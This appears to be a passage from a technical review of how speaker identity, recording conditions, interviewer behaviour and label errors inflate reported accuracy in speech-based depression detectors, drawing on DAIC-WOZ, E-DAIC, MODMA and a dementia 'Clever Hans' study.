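# Recording, speaker and interviewer confounds in depression detection, and their lessons for classifiers of sensitive human states

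## Depression speech datasets and the meaning of a shortcut

Speech-based depression detection uses machine learning to estimate, from a recording of a person talking, whether that person is depressed. It attracts interest because depression has no blood test, clinicians diagnose it through interviews and questionnaires, and depressed people often sound different. In *Speech analysis for detecting depression in older adults*, Martínez-Nicolás, Criado and colleagues (2025) reviewed sixteen studies and found that depressed participants spoke more slowly and quietly, with longer and more variable pauses. They also criticised the studies for small clinical samples and for weak control of other things that alter a voice, above all cognitive impairment.

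Depression detectors are typically trained on recordings of between fifty and three hundred people. When samples are this small and controls are weak, diagnosis can correlate with particular voices, the microphone, the interviewer's habits, the speaker's gender, or the dataset a recording came from. A detector can score well by picking up any of these without detecting any sign of depression. The same can happen to any classifier of a sensitive human state that is trained on few examples with debatable labels.

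### How a detector is built

Every detector starts from a speaking task, in which participants answer an interviewer's questions or read a set text aloud (two of the datasets below use the same Aesop fable, "The North Wind and the Sun"). The session produces an audio file and usually a transcript, made by a typist or speech recognition software. Each participant is also labeled depressed or not depressed, based on a questionnaire or a clinician's assessment.

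The next step converts the sound into numbers called features. Hand-crafted features are measurements that speech scientists chose in advance, such as pitch, loudness and voice quality. One widely used set, eGeMAPS, summarises a recording with 88 of them. The newer alternative is a self-supervised representation. Networks such as wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM learn to predict hidden parts of the signal in large amounts of unlabelled speech, and then convert any stretch of speech into a long vector (1,024 numbers for HuBERT-large). The individual numbers have no agreed meaning, and the vector preserves a good deal of information about the speaker and the recording that is unrelated to depression.

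The last step is the classifier, which maps features to a label. In *AVEC 2016*, Valstar, Ringeval and colleagues (2016) built a simple one as the baseline for a public competition. They measured features 100 times a second, trained a linear support vector machine (a method that looks for a flat boundary between two classes) to label every frame, and gave each interview the label that most of its frames received. In *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?*, Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026) used a more recent method, averaging the wav2vec 2.0 vectors over a segment of speech and passing the average to one linear layer. Text detectors follow the same steps, using the transcript instead of the audio.

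### The main datasets

Much of the evidence on shortcuts comes from a family of recordings called the Distress Analysis Interview Corpus, which *The Distress Analysis Interview Corpus of human and computer interviews* (Gratch, Artstein and colleagues, 2014) introduced. Its best-known portion, DAIC-WOZ, was used in a 2016 competition. *AVEC 2019 Workshop and Challenge* (Ringeval, Cummins and colleagues, 2019) describes the extended version, E-DAIC. Three other public datasets appear often in the literature. *The Androids Corpus* (Tao, Esposito and Vinciarelli, 2023) describes recordings of Italian speakers in mental health centres. *Automatic Depression Detection* (Shen, Yang and Lin, 2022) introduced the EATD corpus, which contains answers from students at a Chinese university. *MODMA dataset* (Cai, Gao and colleagues, 2020) describes recordings of hospital patients and healthy controls,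 also in China. PHQ-8 and SDS in the table are questionnaires that participants fill in themselves.

| Dataset | Speakers | Language | Speaking task | Source of the label | Depressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAIC-WOZ | 189 | English | Interview with a virtual character under human control | PHQ-8 score of 10 or more | 57 (30%) |
| E-DAIC | 275 | English | Same interview, partly under software control | PHQ-8 score of 10 or more | 86 (31%) |
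| ANDROIDS | 118 | Italian | Reading a fable; interview | Psychiatrists' diagnosis | 64 (54%) |
| EATD | 162 | Mandarin | Three questions through an app | SDS index of 53 or more | 30 (19%) |
| MODMA (audio) | 52 | Mandarin | Interview, reading, picture description | Psychiatrists' diagnosis | 23 (44%) |

E-DAIC contains the DAIC-WOZ participants, so the same result on both datasets does not count as two independent confirmations. The datasets also differ widely in how much speech they have per person. An E-DAIC interview averages 16 minutes, while EATD has about 50 seconds of audio per student.

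The virtual character in the two American datasets is Ellie, an animated interviewer on a screen. DeVault, Artstein and colleagues (2014), in *SimSensei Kiosk*, studied 120 face-to-face interviews before giving her a fixed repertoire of 191 utterances. Of these, 87 are interview questions, and most of the rest are listener responses such as "uh huh", "that's great" and "could you tell me more about that?" In the Wizard-of-Oz version (the "WOZ" in the name), two hidden operators controlled her, one choosing her words and the other her gestures. The designers wanted every participant to hear the same precisely delivered questions, but the operators chose what came next based on what the participant had just said, so Ellie's lines can carry information about the diagnosis.

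A later version of Ellie runs without operators. Its designers left out the expressions of surprise, because timing them well seemed to need real understanding of the conversation, and based its requests for more detail on how long the participant had been talking. The training and development sets of E-DAIC mix operator-controlled and autonomous interviews, but the official test set contains only autonomous ones, so its scores reflect a change of interviewer as well as a change of participants.

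### What the labels record

The PHQ-8 is the PHQ-9 without the question on suicidal thoughts. It covers eight symptoms over the past two weeks, each scored from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). The total runs from 0 to 24, and 10 is the usual cut-off for depression. DAIC-WOZ participants completed the questionnaire before their interview with Ellie.

A score of this kind is a screening result. Lin (2026) states in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* that it is not a diagnosis, but the distinction is often lost. Yeh and colleagues, for example, write that a score of 10 or more indicates clinical depression. The score depends on how well people know their own state, how much they are willing to disclose and what they remember (Tao, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Validating Computational Markers of Depressive Behavior*). A cut-off also puts people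 who score 9 and 10 in opposite classes. In DAIC-WOZ, the score hardly separates depression from post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Lin found a rank correlation of 0.84 between participants' PHQ-8 totals and their scores on a PTSD questionnaire, so a detector that predicted the PHQ-8 totals perfectly would also do well on the PTSD scores, and these labels could not show which condition it had learned to detect.

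*Explainable Multimodal Depression Recognition in Clinical Interviews via PHQ-Aligned Symptom Summarization* (2025) describes a re-scoring of DAIC-WOZ symptoms from what people said in the interviews. The new totals correlated at 0.985 with the self-reports, and only 6 of 189 participants would have crossed the cut-off. But the annotators had the questionnaire answers as a reference, so this agreement is weaker evidence that the self-reports match the interviews than independent scoring would have given.

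Some of the yes-or-no depression labels supplied with E-DAIC are wrong. *Leveraging Embedding Techniques in Multimodal Machine Learning for Mental Illness Assessment* (2025) lists 20 people who are labelled negative although their scores put them in the depressed group, almost a quarter of the 86 who reach the cut-off. *When Consistency Becomes Bias* (Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues, 2026) corrected the labels before running its experiments and credits *Leveraging Audio and Text Modalities in Mental Health* (Ali, Fouda and colleagues, 2024) with noting the problem earlier. Other papers apparently still use the uncorrected labels. *Do Depressive Facial Patterns Transfer Across Cultures and Contexts?* (2026) reports about 3.2 healthy participants for each depressed one, which fits the uncorrected labels (209 to 66) rather than the scores (189 to 86, or 2.2 to one). In DAIC-WOZ, only one person's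 label conflicts with their score, which is why some papers count 56 depressed participants and others 57.

MODMA and ANDROIDS use labels based on clinical judgement instead. For MODMA, Cai and colleagues accepted only patients who had a psychiatrist's diagnosis and met the criteria for major depression in a structured interview; they argue that self-rating scales are not comprehensive enough to serve as ground truth. Psychiatrists sometimes disagree, however. Lin describes a 1971 study in which American and British psychiatrists reached different conclusions from the same videotaped interviews, and structured interviews were partly a response to such findings. A clinical label can also be broad. Of the 64 patients in ANDROIDS, 22 had major depressive disorder, 15 had bipolar disorder, and the rest had one of four other diagnoses or no specific one.

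The datasets with better diagnoses recruited patients and controls in different ways, so the two groups may differ in more than depression. Cai and colleagues recruited patients from a hospital and controls through posters, and they excluded controls with any personal or family history of mental disorder. The ANDROIDS patients were in treatment when recorded, while the controls were recruited by word of mouth. EATD avoids this problem because all its volunteers were students at one university, and only the questionnaire separated them into groups.

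### Confounds, shortcuts and where they come from

A confound is a variable, other than the condition of interest, that is associated with the label in a dataset. A shortcut is a cue, other than the signal the developers want to detect, that a trained classifier uses to predict the label. A confound can become a shortcut only if the features carry information about it and the classifier learns to use that information.

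*A corpus-only AUC diagnostic for pooled speech-based depression detection* (Polak, Dudek and Hemmerling, 2026) follows the common description of shortcuts as regularities that are stable within a benchmark. This stability makes them hard to detect with a test set drawn from the same benchmark. Suppose a team records its patients in a clinic with a humming ventilator and its controls in a quiet office, then sets aside a fifth of the participants for testing. The hum predicts the label in the test set as well as it did in training, so a classifier that relies on it scores very well there, but its score collapses in another clinic where the hum no longer separates patients from controls.

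The ventilator is a confound created by the way the team collected the data, so recruiting more people in the same way would only make the association firmer. Careful teams try to prevent such confounds. Cai and colleagues specified a soundproof room, one model of microphone and a distance of about 20 centimetres from the mouth, and Tao and colleagues matched their controls to the patients in age, gender and education. These precautions cover only the variables that the researchers thought of. Pooling datasets can introduce another such confound when the share of depressed speakers differs between them. That share ranged from 11 to 52% across the five collections that Polak and colleagues combined.

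Confounds can also arise by chance in small samples. Bailey and Plumbley (2020), in *Gender Bias in Depression Detection Using Audio Features*, counted the DAIC-WOZ participants by gender. In the training portion of 107 people, 39% of the women and 22% of the men are depressed, compared with 37% and 31% in the validation portion of 35. Depression is more common among women in the general population, so part of the gap is probably real, but its drop from about 16 points to 6 between two portions of one dataset suggests that much of it is due to chance.

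Gender is easy to count, but most accidental associations go unnoticed among the features. If none of the 88 eGeMAPS measurements were related to depression, about four would still differ between the two groups at the conventional 5% significance level. Under the same assumption, so would about fifty of the 1,024 numbers in a HuBERT-large vector. The distinction between these accidental differences and confounds by design matters in practice because adding participants would shrink only the accidental ones.

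### Thousands of segments, 189 people

Researchers often compensate for having few participants by cutting recordings into segments. Yeh and colleagues obtained 6,545 segments from the 189 people in DAIC-WOZ, about 35 each. *Layer-wise Cross-Lingual Depression Detection from Speech* (2026) describes three-second chunks that overlap by half, each given its speaker's label. MODMA already has 29 audio files per participant, and *Audio Frequency-Time Dual Domain Evaluation on Depression Diagnosis* (2025) warns against treating each file as an independent sample.

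Cutting each recording into segments gives the classifier more sound to learn from, but no more people. Each participant filled in the PHQ-8 once, so all 35 of their segments have the same label. The segments also share the speaker's gender, accent, microphone and any head cold. A detector has to find what depressed voices have in common across people, and DAIC-WOZ contains only 57 depressed people, however many segments each recording is cut into. If several of them happen to be hoarse, that coincidence is repeated in 35 segments per person and looks like a well-supported pattern.

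Counting segments instead of speakers also distorts the error bars. Yeh and colleagues tested on 714 segments from 38 speakers. For a classifier with 75% accuracy, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / *n*), which is about 3 percentage points with *n* = 714 and about 14 with *n* = 38. The wider margin is right if the classifier gets either all of a speaker's segments right or all of them wrong. Real classifiers are less uniform than that, but the narrower margin assumes that 19 segments from one speaker are as informative as one segment from each of 19 speakers.

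### Reading the scores

None of the usual performance measures show whether a classifier relies on a shortcut or a genuine signal, but some do reveal when it has learned nothing. For example, the DAIC-WOZ validation set has 12 depressed people and 23 others. Classifier A correctly flags 8 of the 12 and wrongly flags 5 of the 23, while Classifier B labels everyone "not depressed".

| | Accuracy | F1, depressed | F1, not depressed | Macro F1 | Weighted F1 | AUC |
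|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 74% | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Classifier B (always "not depressed") | 66% | 0 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

Accuracy is the share of correct answers, 26 of 35 for A and 23 of 35 for B. The F1 score measures performance on one class at a time. It equals 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*), where *TP* is the number of class members the classifier found, *FP* the number of people it wrongly assigned to the class, and *FN* the number of members it missed. For A and the depressed class, this is 16 / (16 + 5 + 4) = 0.64. Macro F1 is the unweighted average over the two classes. Weighted F1 weights each class by its size, which gives (12 × 0.64 + 23 × 0.80) / 35 for A. B scores higher on weighted F1 than on macro F1 because of this weighting.

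AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen depressed person higher than a randomly chosen non-depressed one, with ties counting half. There are 12 × 23 = 276 such pairs. If A outputs only yes or no, it ranks 144 pairs correctly and ties on 112, so its AUC is (144 + 56)/276, or about 0.72. B ties on every pair, so its AUC is 0.5, the same as chance.

Accuracy means little unless it is compared with the score from always giving the majority answer. Always answering "not depressed" is 81% accurate on EATD. On E-DAIC, it is 69% accurate with the corrected labels and 76% with the faulty ones. On ANDROIDS, where patients are the majority, always answering "depressed" is 54% accurate. F1 on the depressed class is more informative, but a single case can change it noticeably. If A had identified one more depressed person, its F1 would have risen from 0.64 to 0.69.

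AUC has a different limitation, because it measures how well a classifier ranks people and does not depend on the threshold between yes and no. Lin asked eleven open language models to rate the DAIC-WOZ interviews, using many variations of prompt and scoring. Two models had typical AUCs of 0.81 and 0.80. Among 100 people like those in the dataset, 30 of whom screen positive, the first model would flag 24 people and miss 14 of the positives, while the second would flag 80 and miss one.

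## Speaker identity in training and test data

Each DAIC-WOZ participant has one PHQ-8 score, so a program that could recognise the 189 voices could look up their labels without detecting any sign of depression. ANDROIDS, EATD and MODMA also give each person a single label. This matters for evaluation when recordings of the same person appear in both the training and test data, which is called speaker overlap.

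Speaker overlap between training and test data usually arises because a team cuts the recordings into segments before dividing the data. In *Depression recognition using voice-based pre-training model*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2024) cut the DAIC-WOZ interviews into 6,545 segments and randomly assigned 60% to training and 20% each to validation and testing. With about 35 segments per participant, the chance that none of a person's segments landed in the training set is roughly 0.4 to the power of 35, or less than one in a trillion. The detector was 96.49% accurate on the test segments, compared with about 69% for always answering "not depressed". Huang and colleagues took this as a sign that their method generalises well, although almost everyone in the test set was also in the training set.

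A depression detector trained on few people can reduce its training error by learning to recognise their voices. *Avoiding Dominance of Speaker Features in Speech-based Depression Detection* (Zuo and Mak, 2023) gives the extreme case of two training speakers, one depressed and one healthy. Any difference between the two voices separates the classes perfectly, so the detector only needs to identify the speaker. With a hundred speakers there is more to memorise, but voice characteristics are still more prominent in the signal than any effect of depression, and learning them reduces the training error faster. This solution gives the right answer for every training speaker, so only a test on new people can reveal the problem.

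### Demonstrations from 2023

Zuo and Mak showed the effect with the speech of 77 DAIC-WOZ participants. They tested a detector on two validation sets, one of speakers who also appeared in the training data and one of new speakers. Each set had 30 speakers with ten responses per speaker. Macro F1 was much higher for the familiar speakers, but Zuo and Mak present the gap only as a graph, so its direction is clearer than its size. They credit Lopez-Otero and colleagues with observing a similar gap in 2015, using older machine learning methods.

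In another experiment, Zuo and Mak used the official DAIC-WOZ split, in which no participant appears in more than one set. A simple classifier trained on 11,753 segments from the 107 training speakers reached a macro F1 of 0.521 on the validation speakers. With only 4,657 segments, distributed just as unevenly across speakers, it reached 0.537, so more than doubling the amount of speech per person did not improve the score. When they instead took about 40 segments from every speaker, the score rose to 0.649. They suggest that participants with long recordings had dominated the training and that the classifier had overfitted to their voices.

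Ishimaru, Okada and colleagues (2023), in *Classification of Depression and Its Severity Based on Multiple Audio Features*, tested a depression detector on speakers it had been trained on and on new ones. The detector, a neural network that uses correlations between acoustic features, classified DAIC-WOZ speech in frames taken every 10 milliseconds. In the speaker-dependent test, they divided 6.6 million frames from 185 people at random between training and test data. In the speaker-independent test, they divided the people into five groups and tested on each group in turn. F1 for the depressed class was 0.946 with shared speakers and 0.265 with new ones. For the non-depressed class, it fell from 0.978 to 0.731.

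The second of those falls looks milder only because most frames come from people who are not depressed. On average, the detector flagged 24.9% of frames from new depressed speakers and 24.2% of frames from new non-depressed speakers, so it could hardly tell the two groups apart. In the speaker-dependent test, near-identical frames raised the scores, as did familiar voices. Sound changes little in 10 milliseconds, so randomly dividing the frames puts near-copies of the same moment in both the training and test data.

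Ishimaru and colleagues reported both results but used the speaker-dependent one to argue that their model outperformed earlier methods. One of those methods, DepAudioNet, has an F1 of 0.52 for the depressed class in their comparison. Zuo and Mak list the same figure as a result on the official validation set, which contains only new speakers. At least part of the apparent improvement therefore came from an easier test.

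### The size-matched experiment

Comparisons like these have a weakness, because dividing the data differently changes who is in the test set as well as whether those people are also in the training data. Yeh and colleagues designed their April 2026 experiment to change only this overlap. They randomly divided the 189 DAIC-WOZ participants into a group of 151, with 5,117 segments in total, and a group of 38, with 1,428. They then split the segments of each of the 38 people in half, which gave 714 segments for testing and 714 that they could add to the training data.

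Without speaker overlap, the models trained on all 5,117 segments from the 151 people outside the test set. With overlap, they trained on the same number of segments, but 714 of these were spare segments from the 38 test speakers and only 4,403 came from the other 151 people. Both versions were tested on the same 714 segments. If overlap gave no advantage, the models trained with it should do slightly worse, since they had less speech from the other 151 people.

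Yeh and colleagues ran this comparison on three families of models. The simplest is the one described earlier, a linear layer on top of averaged wav2vec 2.0 vectors. The second combines the eGeMAPS measurements with vectors from XLS-R, a multilingual relative of wav2vec 2.0. The third, wav2vec-SLS, uses a weighted sum of all the wav2vec layers instead of only the last. In each family, they either kept the pretrained network frozen or fine-tuned it, so that training on the depression labels also adjusted the network. They also tested how well the speaker could be identified from each model. Random guessing among the 38 speakers would be right 2.63% of the time.

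| Model | Pretrained network | Accuracy without overlap | Accuracy with overlap | Speaker identification with overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2vec, linear layer | Frozen | 54.06% | 76.75% | 95.94% |
| Wav2vec, linear layer | Fine-tuned | 58.74% | 97.65% | 90.95% |
| XLS-R with eGeMAPS | Frozen | 57.28% | 62.32% | 8.26% |
| XLS-R with eGeMAPS | Fine-tuned | 58.68% | 66.99% | 4.62% |
| Wav2vec-SLS | Frozen | 64.47% | 76.26% | 96.22% |
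| Wav2vec-SLS | Fine-tuned | 70.31% | 98.31% | 94.96% |

All six models did better with speaker overlap between the training and test data, by 5 to 39 percentage points. The fine-tuned wav2vec model with a linear layer gained the most, reaching 97.65%, which is close to the accuracy that Huang and colleagues published for a similar model and the same number of segments. Yeh and colleagues also trained versions of the models to discard speaker information, but most of these still did much better with overlap.

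The speaker identification scores partly support the explanation that the models recognise voices. With speaker overlap, the XLS-R models identified few speakers and gained little depression accuracy, while the wav2vec models identified nearly all speakers and gained more. Within the wav2vec models, however, fine-tuning slightly lowered speaker identification but raised depression accuracy with overlap from about 76% to 98%. Without overlap, every model necessarily scored 0% on speaker identification, because a speaker classifier cannot name people who were absent from its training data.

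A likely reason is that a classifier cannot always use the speaker information in its input. Frozen wav2vec vectors distinguish the voices well, but a single linear layer may be unable to separate an arbitrary group of voices from the rest with a flat boundary. Fine-tuning can rearrange the vectors until such a boundary separates them.

Speaker information in a model does not prove that the model has taken a shortcut. Dumpala, Dikaios and colleagues (2023), in *Manifestation of depression in speech overlaps with characteristics*, detected depression using speaker embeddings, which are vectors from networks trained only to tell people apart. No speaker appeared in both the training and test data. On 219 interviews from the DAIC family, their best detector using only these embeddings reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each class) of 63%, against 56% for the same type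 of network with a standard set of acoustic features. Combining the two gave 66%. Chance is 50%, so the signal is weak, but it carried over to new speakers. Some of it may reflect gender or age, which speaker embeddings also encode, rather than depression itself.

### Impossible F1 scores and the level of chance

In six of the 24 rows of their results, Yeh and colleagues report a macro F1 higher than the accuracy, which is impossible with two classes. The fine-tuned wav2vec-SLS model without overlap, for instance, has a macro F1 of 0.7383 and an accuracy of 70.31%. Let *TP* and *TN* be the numbers of depressed and non-depressed cases the classifier got right, *e* the total number of errors, and *f*(*x*) = 2*x* / (2*x* + *e*). The F1 score is *f*(*TP*) for the depressed class and *f*(*TN*) for the other class, and macro F1 is their average. Because the curve of *f* flattens as *x* grows, this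 average is at most the value of *f* halfway between *TP* and *TN*, which is (*TP* + *TN*) / (*TP* + *TN* + *e*), the accuracy.

The macro F1 column sometimes seems to contain the F1 of a single class. A version of the fine-tuned XLS-R model has a macro F1 of 0.7077 and an accuracy of 54.76%, both with and without overlap. A model that gave the same answer for all 714 segments and was right on 391 of them would have this accuracy. Its F1 would be 782 / (782 + 323) = 0.7077 for the class it always chose and zero for the other, so its true macro F1 would be only 0.354.

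If this reading is right, the larger class makes up about 54.8% of the test segments, and a model that always chose that class would score the same. This figure is inferred because Yeh and colleagues do not give the class balance of their test set. On new speakers, the fine-tuned wav2vec model's 58.74% would be only four points above this baseline, and the frozen version's 54.06% would be slightly below it. With 38 test speakers, the cautious margin of error around 58.74% is about 16 points, so the fine-tuned model may have learned nothing that transfers to new people. The fine-tuned wav2vec-SLS model, at 70.31%, looks somewhat better than chance.

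The inferred class balance also suggests an unlucky draw of test speakers. In Huang and colleagues' version of the dataset, 31% of the 6,545 segments come from depressed people. If the 714 test segments divide 391 to 323, at least 45% of them come from depressed people, which leaves a share of about a quarter among the 151 training speakers. A detector biased by this training data toward predicting that speakers are not depressed would be at a disadvantage on this test set, however well it picked up signs of depression. Repeating the experiment with many random draws of 38 people would give a better estimate of accuracy on new speakers.

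These points do not overturn the main finding, which depends only on the accuracies. Both conditions used the same test segments, so an unusual mix of test speakers cannot by itself explain the 39-point gap in accuracy.

### The same effect in other data and models

*Layer-wise Cross-Lingual Depression Detection from Speech* (2026) reports a comparable test with a different network, WavLM, and a simple linear classifier. Allowing the same speakers in both training and test data raised F1 for the depressed class from 0.628 to 0.856 on MODMA and from 0.481 to 0.747 on a 122-person part of E-DAIC. The AUC rose by more than 0.2 on both. Using the test data when scaling the features, another common mistake, changed F1 by less than 0.001, so nearly all the inflation came from how the segments were divided. Some of it probably reflects duplicated audio, however, because neighbouring segments overlap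 and a random division leaves most test segments sharing half their audio with a training segment.

Speaker overlap can also make the detector itself worse. Danylenko and Unold (2025), in *Common Pitfalls and Recommendations for Use of Machine Learning*, trained models to predict PHQ-8 scores from DAIC-WOZ utterances. They set aside a fifth of the participants for a final test, then divided the remaining data into training and validation sets 25 times, either by participant or by utterance. Only dividing by utterance allowed the same speaker to appear in both sets. They measured *R*², the share of the variation in scores that a model explains. *R*² is zero for a model that always guesses the average score and negative for a model with larger squared errors.

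Overlap raised the audio model's *R*² on the validation set from −0.248 to 0.256, making a useless model look promising. On the participants set aside at the start, *R*² fell from −0.058 to −0.250 because overlap prolonged training. Danylenko and Unold, like many researchers, ended training when the error on the validation set stopped improving. With overlap, that error kept falling as the model learned the speakers' voices, so training continued for longer and the model fitted those particular people more closely. For a model that used transcripts instead of audio, overlap inflated *R*² less on the validation set and made no difference on new people.

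In *The Illusion of Detection*, Sha, Qualter and colleagues used a much simpler method to isolate the effect of matching voices. They took recordings of American clinic patients reading the same passage aloud and cut each one in half. A nearest-neighbour classifier then labelled each second half by majority vote among the five most similar first halves in its training data. When the training data included the test speakers' own first halves, the classifier identified 60% of the depressed speakers, compared with 42% when it did not. In both cases, it correctly labelled 68% of the others as not depressed. Overall accuracy rose only from 65% to 67% because just 13% of the participants were depressed, so a team that looked only at accuracy might have missed the effect. The improvement is also modest because a speaker's own recording supplies only one of the five votes.

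Work on emotion recognition suggests that having the same speakers in training and test data can raise scores even when a speaker's identity does not determine the label. Baah-Mensah and Owusu (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, retested 21 combinations of model and dataset and found that scores fell by between 6.9 and 63.1 percentage points when no speaker appeared in both training and test data. In many emotion datasets, each actor performs every emotion, so recognising the actor is not enough to identify the emotion, but a classifier can still learn how that actor sounds when angry or sad.

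### How common overlap is in published work

Danylenko and Unold reviewed 66 papers that predicted depression severity on DAIC-WOZ. At least six had speaker overlap between training and test data, and another 16 described their data preparation too vaguely to rule it out, so between 9% and 33% of the papers had overlap. Only five of the 66 met the review's minimum documentation standards, and all five used the official split and had no overlap.

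Sha and colleagues give a higher figure, concluding that 12 of 25 depression studies had overlap or were at high risk of it. Some of these judgements rest on thin evidence. They flagged two studies because the training and validation curves looked suspiciously similar, and a third because it was about identifying speakers. Without those three, nine remain, including one by Ishimaru and colleagues, who also reported a speaker-independent result.

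### One recording per person

Ishimaru and colleagues defend the speaker-dependent test as a measure of how well a detector would recognise returning patients, and Yeh and colleagues describe their overlap condition as "repeated diagnosis". DAIC-WOZ cannot test this because its participants came only once. The "return visit" is another few minutes of the same interview, with the same PHQ-8 score. A clinic would record a returning patient weeks or months later, usually to find out whether anything had changed. A detector that had memorised patients' voices would repeat their old diagnoses, so it would be wrong about those who had recovered or relapsed.

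Testing a detector on returning patients would require several recordings of each person, made on different days and with different labels. Dumpala and colleagues collected such recordings from 65 people whose depression scores changed between sessions, but used them to study speaker recognition rather than to test a detector. They found that changes in severity affected how well a person's voice could be matched across recordings. Even the vocal features that identify a person are therefore not entirely fixed, which is another reason not to treat two halves of one interview as two visits.

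With only one recording per person, it is also impossible to tell exactly what the models in these experiments recognised. Two segments of one interview share the speaker's voice, the speaker's mood that day and the recording conditions. Yeh and colleagues removed Ellie's speech and the background silence, but the room and the microphone still affect the sound of the participant's own words. Their 39-point gap therefore measures the combined advantage of having the same speaker and the same session in the training data. To separate the two, researchers would have to train on one session and test on another with the same people, recorded in a different room with different equipment.

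## Microphones, rooms and background noise

Splitting a dataset by speaker prevents a classifier from benefiting from familiar voices, but it doesn't remove differences in recording conditions. If a noise occurs only in the patients' recordings, like the ventilator hum described earlier, the classifier can use it to identify patients it has never heard before. The clearest demonstration of this shortcut comes from dementia research, while direct evidence for depression is much more limited.

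### What a recording adds to a voice

A microphone never picks up a voice alone. The walls reflect the sound, so the microphone also receives delayed and weaker copies of it, as *Automatic Quality Control and Enhancement for Voice-Based Remote Parkinson's Disease Detection* (2019) explains. Background noise arrives at the same time. The microphone then strengthens some frequencies and weakens others, and the gain setting scales the result. At frequency *f*, the recorded spectrum is roughly

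*Y*(*f*) = *g* · *M*(*f*) · [*R*(*f*) · *S*(*f*) + *N*(*f*)]

where *S* is the voice, *R* the effect of the room, *N* the noise, *M* the effect of the microphone and *g* the gain.

Many detectors use mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), which start from the logarithm of the energy in a series of frequency bands. When the noise is weak, the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

log |*Y*| = log *g* + log |*M*| + log |*R*| + log |*S*|

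The gain, the microphone and short echoes add the same amount to the features at every moment of a recording. Averaging the features over an interview leaves that amount in place. Subtracting each recording's average would remove it, but also remove whatever is constant in the speaker's voice.

When the speaker pauses, *S* is zero and only *g* · *M* · *N* remains. Apart from breaths and fading echoes, a pause contains no sound from the speaker, but it is still affected by the room and the equipment. Researchers can therefore train a classifier on silence to look for recording shortcuts.

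Moving a microphone from 15 to 100 centimetres away from the mouth lowers the direct sound of the voice by about 16 decibels (20 × log₁₀(100/15)), while echoes and background noise stay about as loud. Turning up the gain restores the level of the voice but amplifies the echoes and noise by the same amount.

Recording conditions affect some vocal features more than others. Measured loudness depends directly on the speaker's distance from the microphone and on the recording gain. Jitter and shimmer measure small irregularities in the timing and strength of successive vocal-fold vibrations, and both rise when noise makes neighbouring cycles less alike. Pitch is less affected, because a microphone that alters the tone of a voice does not alter its rate of vibration, although heavy noise can cause measurement errors. *Pre-trained Convolutional Neural Networks Identify Parkinson's Disease from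 Spectrogram Images* notes that telephone lines carry only frequencies from about 0.3 to 3.4 kHz. They therefore lose much of the sound of consonants such as "s".

Recording conditions that vary at random across patients and controls lower a classifier's scores by making depression harder to detect. They raise the scores only if they differ between the groups, which can easily happen when patients are recruited through a clinic and controls are not. *Depressive Mood Assessment Method Based on Emotion Level Derived from Voice*, a Japanese study from 2021, used recordings of depressed outpatients talking to their doctors in hospital. The healthy participants read set phrases aloud in a quiet place, in sessions that began about four months after the last patient recordings. The microphone was either about 100 centimetres from the speaker or clipped to the chest, about 15 centimetres from the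 mouth. A classifier trained on such data could separate the groups by the room or the task, whether or not depression changed anyone's voice.

### Detecting dementia from silence

The Pitt corpus contains recordings of people with probable or possible Alzheimer's disease and of healthy older people, all describing the same picture. Published classifiers had reached up to 94% accuracy on the original recordings. Audio-only classifiers reached 73 to 79% on versions that competition organisers had cleaned of noise and adjusted to a common volume.

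Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024) investigated this gap in their paper *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unconscious body language. The researchers fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 on the corpus and used one recording per participant, so speaker overlap cannot explain their results. Of the 267 participants they drew on, 168 had dementia, so always answering "dementia" would be about 63% accurate.

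The classifier was 97.2% accurate using the first 35 seconds of each original recording. Liu and colleagues found this suspicious because the same method was only about 80% accurate on the competition versions and on a Mandarin dataset that used the same picture.

Next, they trained a classifier on the participants' speech alone and tested it on the interviewers' speech, giving each interviewer the label of the person they were interviewing. It was 83.1% accurate. In the Mandarin data, the same procedure was 64.1% accurate, not far above the 59% of participants who were healthy. An interviewer might speak more slowly or offer more prompts to someone with dementia, so this test alone does not prove that the classifier was using the recording conditions.

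Finally, they joined the silent parts of each recording and trained a classifier on 35 seconds of the result. It was 98.9% accurate, or about three mistakes in 260 recordings. Accuracy was even higher on silence than on the participants' own speech, as one would expect if speech partly covered the noise the classifier relied on. One classifier that used a standard set of 6,373 hand-crafted acoustic features was 87.6% accurate on silence.

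Breathing sounds are an unlikely explanation, because silence from the Mandarin recordings gave an accuracy of only 57.3%. That figure comes from 65 recordings, so its margin of error is about 12 percentage points. The result rules out an accuracy close to the Pitt result, but silence in the Mandarin recordings could still help a classifier modestly.

Liu and colleagues then processed both datasets with spectral gating, which estimates the level of steady noise in each frequency band and suppresses sound below it. They also scaled every recording to the same peak volume.

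| Input | Pitt, original | Pitt, processed | Mandarin, original | Mandarin, processed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole recording | 97.2% | 82.0% | 81.0% | 80.7% |
| Participant's speech | 90.3% | 77.4% | 73.5% | 74.8% |
| Silence | 98.9% | 63.1% | 57.3% | 58.8% |

Processing lowered the accuracy on silence from the Pitt recordings to what always answering "dementia" would achieve. It hardly affected the Mandarin results, so it probably removed little useful speech information. About 15 points of the original 97.2% therefore seem to come from noise and volume. Liu and colleagues did not trace the difference to a particular room or machine.

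The processed recordings may still contain the shortcut. Spectral gating removes faint noise between words but does not undo the effects of the microphone and the room on the words themselves. Some information may also remain in the silence. In the larger of the two competition datasets, where the classes are almost equal, classification from silence was still 61.3% accurate on 235 recordings. The margin of error is about 6 points, so chance is unlikely to explain this result. It could reflect leftover noise, or faint speech that the software wrongly labelled as silence.

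### When every patient sits in the same room

Denoising was an effective test for Pitt because the sound that distinguished the groups was largely steady noise. Jelić, Jambrošić and colleagues (2026) faced a harder case in *Acoustic Features of Sustained Phonation for Schizophrenia Classification*. They recorded 41 patients with schizophrenia in one room at a clinic and 43 healthy controls at seven other sites. Everyone used the same laptop and headset, with the microphone 10 centimetres from the mouth. The classifier received only half a second of the vowel "ah", from recordings that had already been denoised and normalised for volume.

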